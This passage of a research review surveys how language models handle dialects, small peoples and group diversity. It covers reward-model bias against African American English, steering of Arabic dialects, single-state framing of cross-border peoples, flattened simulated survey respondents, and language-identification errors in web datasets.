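Once a model almost never uses a dialect by default, its replies cannot show whether further training pushes it away from the dialect. Kou and colleagues looked at probabilities instead. They took a standard reply to each request and rewrote it in the user's variety, so that the two replies differed only in features of the variety. Write r(x, y) for how much a training stage changes the average log-probability per token that the model gives to reply y after request x. The matching bonus is

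MB = [r(dialect request, matching reply) − r(dialect request, standard reply)] − [r(standard request, matching reply) − r(standard request, standard reply)].

Subtracting the same comparison for a request in the standard variety removes any general shift towards or away from dialect text. The difference is positive if the stage encourages the model to answer in dialect specifically when the user writes in it.

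Preference optimisation produced a negative bonus for African American English in nine of the ten families, while the bonus for British and Australian spelling was not detectably negative in nine. After the researchers adjusted for the length of the replies and their probability before preference optimisation, the bonus was higher for the two kinds of spelling than for African American English and Singlish in all ten families. The average difference was 0.020 per token in natural logarithms, which over a reply of 50 tokens amounts to a factor of e^(50 × 0.020), or about 2.7, in relative probability.

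This finding is less firm than the uniform result suggests. The researchers chose this analysis after registering their plan. The registered analysis gave the same direction in nine families, but the interval excluded zero in only two. Without the adjustment, OLMo-2-32B showed the opposite pattern. The comparison also sets spelling against mostly grammatical features, and it may be easier for a model to change *color* to *colour* than to change its verb forms. But Singlish particles and British spelling, which both involve individual words, still got opposite signs in seven of ten families. The preference for prestigious spelling therefore looks real, but it is unclear whether prestige causes it.

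Raters' opinions of dialect replies are probably not the main reason models answer in the standard variety, because raters rarely see dialect. The researchers' programs detected dialect features in only 0.81% of the prompts in OLMo-2-7B's preference data and 0.64% of those in Tülu 3's. Even these shares may be too high, since experts confirmed only three of 18 real chatbot requests that the programs had flagged. If nearly all the preferred replies are in Standard English, a model may learn that good answers are in Standard English, whatever dialect the user writes in.

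Some developers also use a reward model, a program trained to score replies as human raters would, to guide preference training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of these models in *Rejected Dialects*. They used rules to translate 1,843 prompts from an existing benchmark, along with a better and a worse reply to each, into African American English. On the translated texts, the reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better reply, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

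The mistakes can be serious. One reward model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that revealed the number when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in Standard English, but it reversed that order when the question read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 reward models also scored a standard reply above a dialect one when the prompt was in the dialect, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. This preference would push an assistant towards replying in Standard English to users who write in African American English. But the dialect text was generated by rules, and speakers had rated the output of one of the two rule sets at only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have marked down awkward text. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, six models scored the standard version significantly higher, nine scored the dialect version higher and two showed no clear difference.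 Reward models normally score replies to prompts, and these texts had no prompts, so this comparison does not settle whether the models are biased against dialect replies or against awkward text.

### Dialects that models have not learned

*Meenz bleibt Meenz* found that language models know very few words of the Mainz dialect. It tested them with a dictionary of 2,351 dialect words defined in Standard German. When asked to define words such as *Schimmes* ("hunger"), the best of 12 models, Llama 3.3 70B, was right 6.27% of the time. When given the definition and asked for the dialect word, the best model, GPT-OSS 120B, was right 1.51% of the time. These models lack the ability to recognise or produce the dialect's words, unlike models that can write African American English at half the authentic rate on request.

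Five example exchanges raised Command R+'s dialect fidelity on every kind of Arabic text. But in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, examples raised the best score for definitions only to 9.24%, and extracted rules raised it to 8.37%. Examples can show a model which variety to use but cannot supply thousands of words it never learned.

The dictionary dates from 1966, and the dialect has been losing words since then, so present-day speakers might not know some of the listed words either. The test covered only open models, the newest from 2025. Still, the same models did well on English words, and the age of the word list seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

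A model that lacks the ability to answer in a dialect needs training text to gain it. *DiaLLM* cites earlier work on Québec French in which extra pretraining on the variety narrowed the gap with little loss in the model's other scores. This requires enough text in the dialect, so the scarcity of such text and the filters that remove it from training data limit what any later stage can do.

### Changing the default

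One remedy for a model that can already write a dialect is to add dialect replies to its preference data. Kou and colleagues tried this with OLMo-2-1B, using pairs that taught it to prefer a reply in African American English or Singlish to the same reply in Standard English. Adding up to 20,000 pairs, 14% of the data, had no effect on features absent from the pairs. Adding 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, raised convergence on those features by 0.043 on average.

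The model learned to write more dialect, but not to match the amount the user wrote. As a side effect, it began to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English, at 0.10 to 1.06 features per 100 words. Its Singlish replies contained up to 9.47 times as many of the trained features as the users' requests, while its African American English replies contained fewer than half as many.

The researchers then designed what they call calibrated accommodation pairs, which teach the model three preferences:

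- For a dialect user, it should prefer a reply with about as much dialect as the request to one in Standard English.
- For the same user, it should prefer that reply to one with dialect features in every sentence.
- For a user of Standard English, it should prefer the standard reply to the one full of dialect.

On OLMo-2-1B, these pairs raised convergence on untrained features by 0.173, four times the gain from the simpler pairs. Users of Standard English saw almost no change, and the model followed instructions as well as before. Without the pairs that penalise excess, the gain rose to 0.583, but the model then added 7.36 dialect features per 100 words when users explicitly asked for Standard English. Fine-tuning the model on the matching replies alone, without preference pairs, did not raise convergence.

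Even so, the method met only two of the five criteria set in advance. Its African American English replies had 0.17 of the users' dialect density, no better than with the simpler pairs. The amount of Singlish in its replies hardly varied with the amount in the request, and it still wrote some dialect for users who asked for Standard English. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the gain in convergence was 0.017, too small to meet the first criterion, while the simpler pairs gained 0.154. Calibration helps, but the method is not ready for an assistant because it worked on a one-billion-parameter model and nearly failed on an eight-billion-parameter one.

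*DiaLLM* started at the pretraining stage, training versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B on about 20 million tokens of English from 18 countries and regions. It then fine-tuned them for Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Excluding ties, annotators judged the fine-tuned Llama's output more dialectal than the ordinary assistant's in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. Each variety had two annotators, and their agreement on Australian English was close to chance.

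The extra pretraining lowered scores on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, though later training stages sometimes reversed the loss. In the version of the experiment that targeted no particular variety, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 70.0 to 55.9 after the extra pretraining, then rose to between 73.0 and 74.2 after preference training. Llama 3.1's score instead kept falling, from 46.5 to 45.4 after the extra pretraining and then to 30.7 after one kind of reinforcement learning.

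One preference-training method, GRPO, rewarded the model mainly for the number of dialect features that a classifier detected, and it scored highest of all the methods on that measure. But when another language model, Phi-4, compared the preference-training methods directly, it rated GRPO's output the least dialectal for all three varieties. Human annotators most often picked a different method as the most dialectal, and a separate count of recognisable dialect markers found the fewest in GRPO's text for Llama and Qwen. The classifier relied on the standard database of English dialect features, which does not show what makes a text sound right to a variety's speakers. The fine-tuned models could produce lines such as "align with me core values", which uses a correct Northern British feature in a sentence that nobody would say.

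A model's internal activations can be changed without retraining it. Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, tried this on two models built for Arabic, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B. They ran thousands of pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in a dialect and one in Modern Standard Arabic, through the model and averaged the difference between their activations at one layer. This gives a vector v that points from the standard towards the dialect. While the model writes, they add it to the activations h at that layer:

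h(new) = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. They compared this with a narrower method that amplifies only individual neurons that are unusually active for one dialect.

Changing only the selected neurons could strengthen some dialects when the prompt was already in dialect, but it could not get the model to answer a standard prompt in dialect. Adding the vector worked in both cases. The selected neurons made up under 1% of the candidates and captured only 5% to 21% of the direction that separates a dialect from the standard, so dialect is spread across many parts of the model.

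In one experiment, adding the vector for only the first 10 to 20 tokens was enough for ALLaM to continue in the dialect by itself. A model that couldn't write the dialect would have drifted back to the standard variety, so ALLaM's problem seems to lie in how it begins its reply. Fanar needed the vector throughout its reply, which suggests that it has a stronger default towards the standard variety or a weaker command of the dialects.

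Steering also has drawbacks. At higher strengths, ALLaM's text became less coherent. For Moroccan, the dialect score kept rising while a judge model rated the replies lower, so a developer who watched only the dialect score would set the strength too high. The method also needs parallel sentences. The vectors became stable at about 4,000 pairs, which a collection of Arabic dialects can supply but a dialect like that of Mainz cannot.

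### Who should decide which variety a model uses

Even if models can be made to answer in a dialect, its speakers may not want them to. Kou and colleagues write that this is for the speakers to decide, and they cite research in which Black Americans asked for a choice. *DiaLLM* similarly says that speakers do not all need replies in their own variety but "should have the option". Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used Standard English. The linguists and other native speakers who worked with Oh and colleagues also preferred assistants that used far fewer dialect features than people do.

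All these results are about English, where most speakers of a dialect can also read the standard comfortably. Robinson and colleagues point out that Arabic speakers learn the standard variety at school, and that many with little schooling are not proficient in it. These speakers may find an answer in Modern Standard Arabic hard to use, whatever tone they think an assistant should take.

Models also need to follow a user's choice of variety. One of Robinson's co-authors needed 14 turns of conversation in Egyptian Arabic before ChatGPT answered in the dialect. After training with calibrated pairs, OLMo-2-1B still added some dialect when the user had asked for Standard English.

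## Do models merge neighbouring peoples and flatten the differences within them?

Language models do both, but how often depends on the model, the language of the question and how clearly written sources distinguish the peoples. Researchers have mostly tested whether models merge a small people into a larger unit, such as a state, a census category or a national majority, and rarely whether they attribute one people's customs to a neighbouring people.

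### A people on both sides of a border

Sun and colleagues studied nine cases, including the Dai, Miao, Wa, Lahu and Jingpo, as well as the Hani of China and the Akha of Thailand, whose shared culture a model affirmed in one answer and denied in another. For each people, they compiled a card of facts from ethnographic, historical and linguistic research and wrote 11 open questions in English and Chinese, such as "Describe the history of the Dai people" and "Can a person be both Dai and Thai?" They paired each open question with a yes-or-no question about a documented tie across the border. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered all the questions in both languages, giving 396 open answers.

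Besides the scores from 4 to 12, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label five kinds of single-state framing. When asked in Chinese about the Wa, for example, DeepSeek described them as one of China's ethnic minorities and never mentioned Wa State in Myanmar. When asked whether someone could be both a Chinese Jingpo and a Wunpawng, a collective name among the Kachin of Myanmar, DeepSeek stated Chinese policy on minorities and did not answer the question.

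At least one of the five kinds appeared in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese answers. Both models did worse in Chinese than in English, as did three others tested later. Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen3.6-Max, replaced an answer with policy language.

These percentages are less certain than the scores. One person per people, with community ties and training in ethnology, scored 16 of the answers by hand. Their scores agreed well with those of the model that judged all 396 (a coefficient of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody checked the labels behind the 10.1% and 62.6% in the same way, and an answer can favour one state without fitting any of the five kinds. Still, labelling errors are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

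### Why the problem looks like framing

The models correctly answered the matching yes-or-no question about the cross-border tie in 316 of the 396 cases. If they told single-state stories because they lacked the facts, the stories in those 316 cases should have scored higher than the rest for conveying the tie, but they did not. For the three models tested later, stories averaged 8.45 when the model had answered correctly and 8.79 when it had not.

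A model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck, so the "known" group includes some unknown facts, which makes the two groups look more alike. A few failures also happened earlier, when the models had to retrieve the fact. In four cases, both models answered wrongly in Chinese but correctly in English, so the language of the question affected retrieval. All five models got one fact about the Lahu wrong in both languages, which makes it the best candidate for a fact they never stored.

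The single-state frame probably comes from official categories. In the 1950s, the Chinese government began sorting the country's population into what are now 56 recognised peoples, called *minzu*, each with a fixed name and boundary. The Dai category merges the Tai Lue of Xishuangbanna with the Tai Nüa of Dehong, but it stops at the Chinese border and so leaves out the Shan of Myanmar, who speak a related language.

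Censuses, encyclopedias and policy documents describe people under these names, and a model trained on such texts learns to describe them in relation to the state. This would explain why models do so more often when asked in Chinese. Sun and colleagues could not test this explanation because they had no access to the models' training data. All nine peoples also have an official category in China, so the study had no comparison group without one.

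### One label for 21 peoples

American statistics often put everyone of Asian descent under a single label, which can hide large differences in health. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage, Jayprakash and colleagues (2025), in *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs*, tested whether GPT-3.5 distinguishes the groups under that label. They asked it for the main health concerns of 21 groups, from Bangladeshi to Vietnamese Americans, and of Asian Americans in general. They collected 1,000 answers for each, used a program to extract the conditions, and dropped any that came up fewer than five times.

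On average, 63% of the conditions listed for a group were also on the general list, but this overlap alone does not show merging, since diabetes and heart disease concern nearly everyone. The general list's resemblance to particular groups' lists is a better clue. It ranked conditions much as the Chinese and Taiwanese lists did, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for each, and the Japanese list, at 0.74. The correlation was only 0.30 for Sri Lankans and 0.22 for Indians, although Indian Americans are one of the largest groups. In GPT-3.5's answers, the typical Asian American was East Asian, as the idea of a prototype would suggest.

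Some omissions could do harm. The rate of cervical cancer among Hmong women in California is 36.6 per 100,000, compared with 11.8 among Asian and Pacific Islander women as a whole and 8.0 among non-Hispanic White women. "Cancer" appeared on nearly every group's list, but the researchers did not find the Hmong risk in GPT-3.5's answers. A doctor or patient who relied on the model would have got the average for the larger category.

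The model did make other distinctions correctly. It listed trauma for Hmong, Cambodian, Burmese, Bhutanese and Laotian Americans, many of whom came as refugees, and gallbladder disease for Indian Americans. On average, it listed 1.2 more conditions for Indian Americans than for Asian Americans in general, and 0.8 fewer for Burmese Americans. The researchers tested only this one model, in 2024, so the gaps may be smaller in current models.

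### Guessing a people from a name

In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) had models assign voters to ethnic or religious groups by name and place, then compared the totals with census figures. In a sample from Costa Rica, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 0.2% of voters as Indigenous, compared with 2.4% in the census. In a sample of 500, that is one person instead of 12.

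This result is weak evidence of what Gemini has learned, because Indigenous Costa Ricans often have the same names as other Costa Ricans. Suppose 10% of the people with a certain surname are Indigenous. A model that must choose one label per person will be right most often if it never answers "Indigenous", but it will then count no Indigenous people with that surname, even if it has learned the 10% figure exactly. Asking for the probability that each person is Indigenous and adding up the probabilities would avoid this. The error comes partly from forcing a single answer, as with sentences that are correct in two dialects.

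A model's failure to identify a group means more when people's names do indicate that they belong to it. Yezidis make up 1.2% of Armenia's population. Gemini labelled 1.0% of a sample from Armenia as Yezidi, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.2 labelled no one as Yezidi. The difference is only about five people, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Smaller models show the pattern more clearly. GLM-4.7-Flash labelled 64.0% of its Nepalese sample as Chhetri and 51.5% of its Ugandan sample as Baganda. Each is the largest group in its country, but makes up only about 16.5% of the population in the census. GPT-4o came much closer, with 19.2% and 19.8%. GLM-4.7-Flash overused the largest group's label, just as the model in the worked example labelled most unfamiliar texts "A".

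Models do well when names are distinctive. Gemini's estimates for India's Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Sikhs were all within half a point of the census. In Lebanon, where the voter roll records each person's sect, it correctly labelled 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters, who have distinctive names. It correctly labelled only 55.2% of Druze voters and 12.2% of Roman Catholics, while random guessing among the seven sects would have been right 14% of the time. These comparisons also depend on the model labelling everyone, and the Haiku results showed that some models decline to do so.

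### Members who sound alike

Since about 1980, psychologists have documented a similar flattening in people, who tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Later research linked this tendency to status and power, because members of subordinate groups sometimes see even their own group as more uniform than the dominant one.

In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) looked for the same bias in ChatGPT. They asked the July 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts about an African, Asian, Hispanic or White American man or woman. The texts came in 13 formats, including biographies, introductions and horror stories, with 500 for each combination of group and format and 52,000 in all. They used a second program to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning,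 and then computed the cosine similarity of each pair of texts written from the same prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

The texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to one another than the texts about White Americans were. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Two of the most similar stories about African American men began "In a world divided by prejudice, he" and described a hero who overcame stereotypes.

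All three gaps also appeared with six other methods of computing the vectors. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations, and this result was less stable. With two of these methods, texts about White and Asian American women were more varied than texts about men of the same group.

Statistical significance means little here, because the researchers compared 13 million pairs made from 52,000 texts, and each text appears in 499 pairs. The size of the gap matters more, and a third of a standard deviation is modest. Part of the gap arose because texts about the three minorities dealt with hardship more often, but a gap remained among texts about hardship and among texts about other things. Because the study had no human texts for comparison, it shows that ChatGPT varied its texts less for some groups than for others, but not that it portrayed any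 group as more uniform than its members are.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 human participants in the United States. They defined 16 identities by race, gender, age and disability, and asked both the participants and the models open questions on subjects such as immigration or what it is like to be a woman in America. The models' answers were less varied than those of real members of the groups. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

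Participants also answered as members of groups they did not belong to. On questions about life as a member of the group, the models' answers often resembled these imitations more than members' own answers. This was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people.

When language models imitate members of a group, they can flatten it by making every member talk about the trait that defines it. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that this happens because writers rarely state their own identity, so much of the text that names a group comes from outsiders. In support of this, they found that replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often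 brought the models' answers closer to those of the group's members.

### Simulated survey respondents

Surveys give a clearer measure of flattening, because researchers know how real people's answers are spread. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) divided respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters' opinions, into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion. They asked four models to answer as a member of each subgroup, and recorded the probability that the model gave to every option instead of collecting many answers. The table shows the share of subgroups in which more than 95% of the answers were the same.

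| Source of answers | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | not reported |

The survey figures are probably too high. The survey had about 6,500 respondents in 395 subgroups, an average of 16 each, and some subgroups had far fewer. A subgroup with a single respondent is unanimous by definition. The larger models therefore flattened opinions more than the table suggests, and the two smaller ones may also have flattened opinions on abortion, although their figures look normal.

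Li and colleagues explain this by what a model gains from being right. Suppose that a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and the model answers i with probability qᵢ. The chance that its answer matches a random member is

U = Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ p₁,

where p₁ is the share of the most common opinion. The model reaches this maximum by giving that opinion every time. In a group split 60 to 40, a model that copied the split would match a random member 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a model that always gave the majority view would match 60% of the time. A model trained to be right would thus erase the minority of 40%. This is the same incentive that makes "Indigenous" a poor guess for a Costa Rican name.

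The argument does not fit pretraining, however. Pretraining penalises a model by −log q for the token that actually came next, and the average penalty, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares. For the 60–40 group, the average penalty is 0.67 if the model copies the split and 1.23 if it gives the majority view 95% of the time. Both Li and colleagues and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame training that rewards the likelier text, but training on likelihood alone rewards keeping the minority view. Post-training is a more likely cause, because preference optimisation and reinforcement learning can favour one good answer over a spread of answers that matches the real one. All the models that Li and colleagues tested had been through post-training, and comparing them with their base versions would show whether post-training caused the flattening.

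The amount of detail in the prompt about a person also changes the answer. When the prompt gave only the person's sex, race and education, GPT-4 mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When Li and colleagues added religion, it mostly answered that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. Combining the answers for many narrow subgroups thus produced more variety than asking about a broad group, but the combined answers did not match GPT-4's direct answer for the broad group. Its expected accuracy for women fell from about 0.5 when the prompt gave only their sex to about 0.35 when the researchers combined all the detailed profiles.

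### The 2026 test

A model may reproduce an old survey's results because it saw them in training. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by predicting answers to questions that had not yet been asked. They used the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of residents of Baltimore City and the surrounding county. They gave GPT-4.1 a demographic profile of each of 1,271 people who took part in 2025, along with that person's answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey. The researchers registered its predictions in July 2026, before the survey went out, and 1,161 residents later answered the same questions.

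The simulated respondents agreed with one another more than the residents did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance of their answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the residents. 85% of the simulated respondents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of residents, and all the simulated respondents said they never cycled. The 258 earlier answers made each simulated person different from the next, but their answers still varied too little. Two versions of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned on earlier surveys were better at predicting which questions would divide people, but they still underestimated how much.

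GPT-4.1 nevertheless predicted which questions would separate groups. Bafna and colleagues measured each group difference in standard deviations, with a sign for its direction, and compared the model's ranking of the questions with the residents' ranking. They also compared random halves of the residents with each other to see how well any prediction could do.

| Groups compared | Model and residents, rank correlation | Two halves of the residents |
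|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model met the registered standard on the first three comparisons but not on the last, between conservatives and liberals. The two groups differed little on these mostly local questions, so even two halves of the residents ranked the questions in quite different orders. The failure is weak evidence about whether the model can tell conservatives from liberals on national politics.

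When the researchers ignored direction and ranked the questions only by the size of the gap, the model did better than chance only for city and county, not for the other three pairs. The prompt for each simulated person also included 258 real answers, which may have supplied much of the difference between groups. For a people that no survey has covered, a model would have only what it learned in training.

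### Why groups can stay apart while their members converge

A model can flatten the differences within two groups and still preserve the difference between them, because flattening narrows the spread around each group's average without changing the distance between the averages. Suppose that two groups average 2.4 and 3.4 on a five-point question, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Many members of the first group then score above the second group's average. If a model reproduced these averages but gave each group a standard deviation of 0.25, the groups would barely overlap, and the model would misrepresent many people in both.

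A narrow spread of answers can even help when the goal is to estimate a group's average. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked people and models what share of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared the estimates with the judgements of at least 50 members of that group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgements.

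A model can match several people at estimating a group's view because one person's yes-or-no judgement is a noisy estimate. If 40% of a group would call a comment toxic, a random member's answer of 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 as an estimate of that share. Averaging the answers of k random members divides this error by k. A model that gives nearly the same estimate every time, but is always off by 0.25, has an error of 0.25² ≈ 0.06, about as good as four people. This consistency makes models poor stand-ins for individuals but helps them here, so their averages can look right even when their answers don't reproduce the differences between people.

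That advantage shrinks for small groups. On a second set of judgements, about the safety of chatbot replies, GPT-OSS-120B's error rose as the group became more specific, for example from people with a college education to Black women with one. It also tended to rise for less common racial groups. Part of the increase may arise because narrow groups have fewer raters, which makes their averages noisier. But Amin and colleagues also found that people were better than most models at predicting which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently. A model may therefore get both the average and the spread wrong for a small group, which would merge it with a larger group and flatten the differences within it.

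### Rarity or status?

Lee and colleagues suggest two causes for the uneven variety in ChatGPT's texts. The first is frequency, because a model trained on more text about a group has more examples to draw on and so writes about it in more varied ways. The second is status. If the dominant group wrote most of the training text and described other groups by a few stereotyped traits, a model would learn those traits no matter how often those groups appeared.

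Women are a useful test because they are not rare in text. If frequency were the only cause, ChatGPT should have varied its texts about women and men equally, but it made women slightly more alike. If status were the only cause, one would expect a larger gender gap. The gap was about a ninth of the gap for African Americans, and among White and Asian Americans its direction changed with the method. The gender result is therefore weak evidence against either cause as a complete explanation, and it is too small and unstable to decide between them.

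White Americans pose another problem for a simple count of names. Many readers assume a person is White, so writers rarely mention it, and the phrase "White American" is probably uncommon for such a large group. Yet ChatGPT's texts about White Americans were the most varied. A model may treat them as people in general and draw on the huge amount of text that mentions no race. Frequency could then still be the cause, but it would be the frequency of all the text the model connects with a group, which a word count doesn't measure.

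Most other comparisons don't separate the two causes. Black Americans are both a smaller group than White Americans and a lower-status one, so either cause could explain a model's larger error for them. In the border study, 48% of answers about the Dulong and Rawang, a small highland community, used single-state framing, compared with 14% of answers about the Jingpo and Kachin. This fits the rarity explanation, but the study covered nine peoples with 44 answers about each, so differences in the questions or in the written histories of these groups could also explain the gap.

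Lee and colleagues propose training two otherwise identical models, one of them on text balanced by race or gender, and comparing how varied their output is. A cheaper test would compare groups in which rarity and low status don't occur together, such as a small prosperous people and a large disadvantaged one. Researchers would need to measure how varied each group's real members are, since groups differ in this.

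Small peoples have played almost no part in this research. Lee and colleagues left out Native Americans, and they expect that smaller groups would show an even stronger effect. Stereotype tests have a similar gap, as *IndoBias* (Hanif, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) explains in its study of Indonesia, which has more than 1,300 ethnic groups. The usual method tests whether a model prefers a familiar stereotype to its opposite, and the researchers kept a stereotype only if at least three of five Indonesian annotators recognised it. This leaves out peoples about whom most Indonesians have no fixed idea.

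Hanif and colleagues added a second test in which models choose between a positive and a negative description of 336 groups and institutions, 81 of them ethnic groups. In one example, a model labelled the Korowai, a marginalised people of Papua, "lawless" and the Sundanese, Indonesia's second-largest ethnic group, "law-abiding". The model did distinguish a small people from a large one, but there was no basis for distinguishing them by lawfulness.

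## What happens to small languages and dialects before training begins?

Small languages and dialects are rare in training data partly because some of their text is lost between the web and the dataset. Programs sort and discard billions of pages, and a small variety can lose text at each step. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pipeline. The pipeline started from 96 snapshots of the web that the Common Crawl foundation made between 2013 and 2024, and produced about 5 billion documents under 1,868 labels, each for one language in one script. Only 1,226 of those labels have more than 100 documents, and only 203 have at least 10,000.

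Suppose a crawled page is in Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language. After blocking adult sites and extracting the text, the pipeline estimates the probability that the page is in English. Pages that score at least 0.65, about 40% of the total, belong to a separate English dataset, and FineWeb2 uses the rest. If the Pidgin page scores that high, it never reaches the program that could have labelled it as Pidgin.

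### How a program identifies a language

Most language identifiers are simple because they have to label billions of pages quickly. *ConLID* (Foroutan, Saydaliev et al., 2025) describes the usual design, which comes from fastText. The program cuts each word into short letter sequences, so *mleko* becomes "mle", "lek" and "eko". It has learned a list of numbers for each sequence and each common word, and it averages these lists over the text. A final layer turns the average into a probability for each label, and the program picks the most probable one.

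These probabilities add up to 1, so a page in a language the identifier has no label for still gets a label, usually that of a similar language. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) called this the problem of "out-of-model cousins". Its identifier covered Kazakh and Kyrgyz only in Cyrillic, and most of the text it labelled Uyghur was really Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The gap still exists. *CHALIS* converted 10,000 lines of Kazakh to Arabic script, and none of the four identifiers it tested labelled any line as Kazakh.

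The number of labels varies greatly between identifiers:

| Identifier | Labels | Datasets that used it |
|---|---|---|
| CLD3 | 107 | mC4 |
| FT176, a version of fastText | 176 | CC-100, CulturaX |
| OpenLID | 193 | HPLT 2 |
| GlotLID | 1,880 | FineWeb2 |

When a language identifier lacks a label for a language or script, it can contaminate the data for a related language. Version 2 of OpenLID had a label for Serbian only in Cyrillic, although many Serbs write in the Latin alphabet. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLID-v3* that half of the "Bosnian" text in the HPLT 3.0 dataset was Serbian in Latin script. Version 2 also labelled 31% of the Occitan samples in one test set as Ligurian. The test set itself had merged two languages, since four of its seven "Occitan" translations were in Francoprovençal, a separate Romance language for which OpenLID had no label.

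GlotLID's longer list reduces such errors, and it has labels for unsupported scripts and garbled text. But these features don't help a variety that has no label and uses a familiar alphabet. About 300,000 people speak South Tyrolean dialects of German, but these have no ISO 639-3 code. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) point out in *Versteasch du mi?* that language catalogues therefore count them as Bavarian at best. An identifier without a Bavarian label would probably label a South Tyrolean page as German. The text may stay in the training data under the larger name, but developers cannot count it separately, give it more weight or check whether a model handles the dialect.

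Covering more languages also has a drawback, because the training text for many of them is narrow. Fedorova and colleagues considered adding about 1,900 languages from GlotLID's training data to OpenLID, and found that for about 1,500 of them the only text was the Bible. An identifier trained on only the Bible in a language will recognise that language best in scripture. In FineWeb2, Bible and Wikipedia sites supply more than half the documents for 70% of the labels. Many of these languages have little else online, but the identifier has probably also missed some everyday writing.

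### The arithmetic of rarity

Even a very accurate identifier can fill a small language's collection with its cousin's text. Suppose that B has 1,000 pages on the web and its cousin A has 10 million. The identifier labels 90% of the B pages correctly and mistakes only 0.1% of the A pages for B. The collection labelled B then contains 900 pages in B and 10,000 in A, so only 900/10,900, or about 8%, of it is in B. Caswell and colleagues give the general formula:

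precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f),

where x is B's share of all pages, r is the share of B pages that the identifier labels B, and f is the share of other pages that it labels B. For 90% of the collection to be in B, the identifier could mislabel at most 100 of the 10 million A pages, or one in 100,000.

An ordinary benchmark hides the problem because it has about the same number of texts in each language. With 1,000 pages of A and 1,000 of B, the same identifier would mislabel one A page as B, and its precision for B would be 99.9%. *GlotLID* (2023) therefore recommends measuring how much of the finished collection is in the wrong language, since f alone is a poor guide to whether the collection is usable. The collection for A is barely affected, since it loses 0.1% of its pages and gains at most 100 pages of B.

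Caswell and colleagues' language identifiers had a median F1 of about 98% on test data, but the collections they produced from the web had a median precision of 5.5%. Word-list filters and a slower, more accurate type of identifier raised the median precision to 71.2%. Penedo and colleagues thought these slower identifiers needed too much compute to run on the whole web, so they relied on word lists.

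Their list for each language contains the words that are typical of it. For a word t and a language l, they compute

affinity(t, l) = count of t in l / count of t in all languages,

and keep the words that score above 0.85. A page labelled B stays if it contains a word from B's list. The formula uses raw counts, which puts small languages with large cousins at a disadvantage. If a word is ten times as frequent in B as in A, but the sample of A is 100 times as large, the word's affinity with B is only 10/(10 + 100), or 0.09. The list for Nigerian Pidgin was so short that the researchers also kept pages whose web address contained a clue such as "naija" or ".ng".

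For three languages, native speakers then read 2,000 random documents each:

| Label | In the right language before the filter | After the filter | Genuine documents that the filter kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

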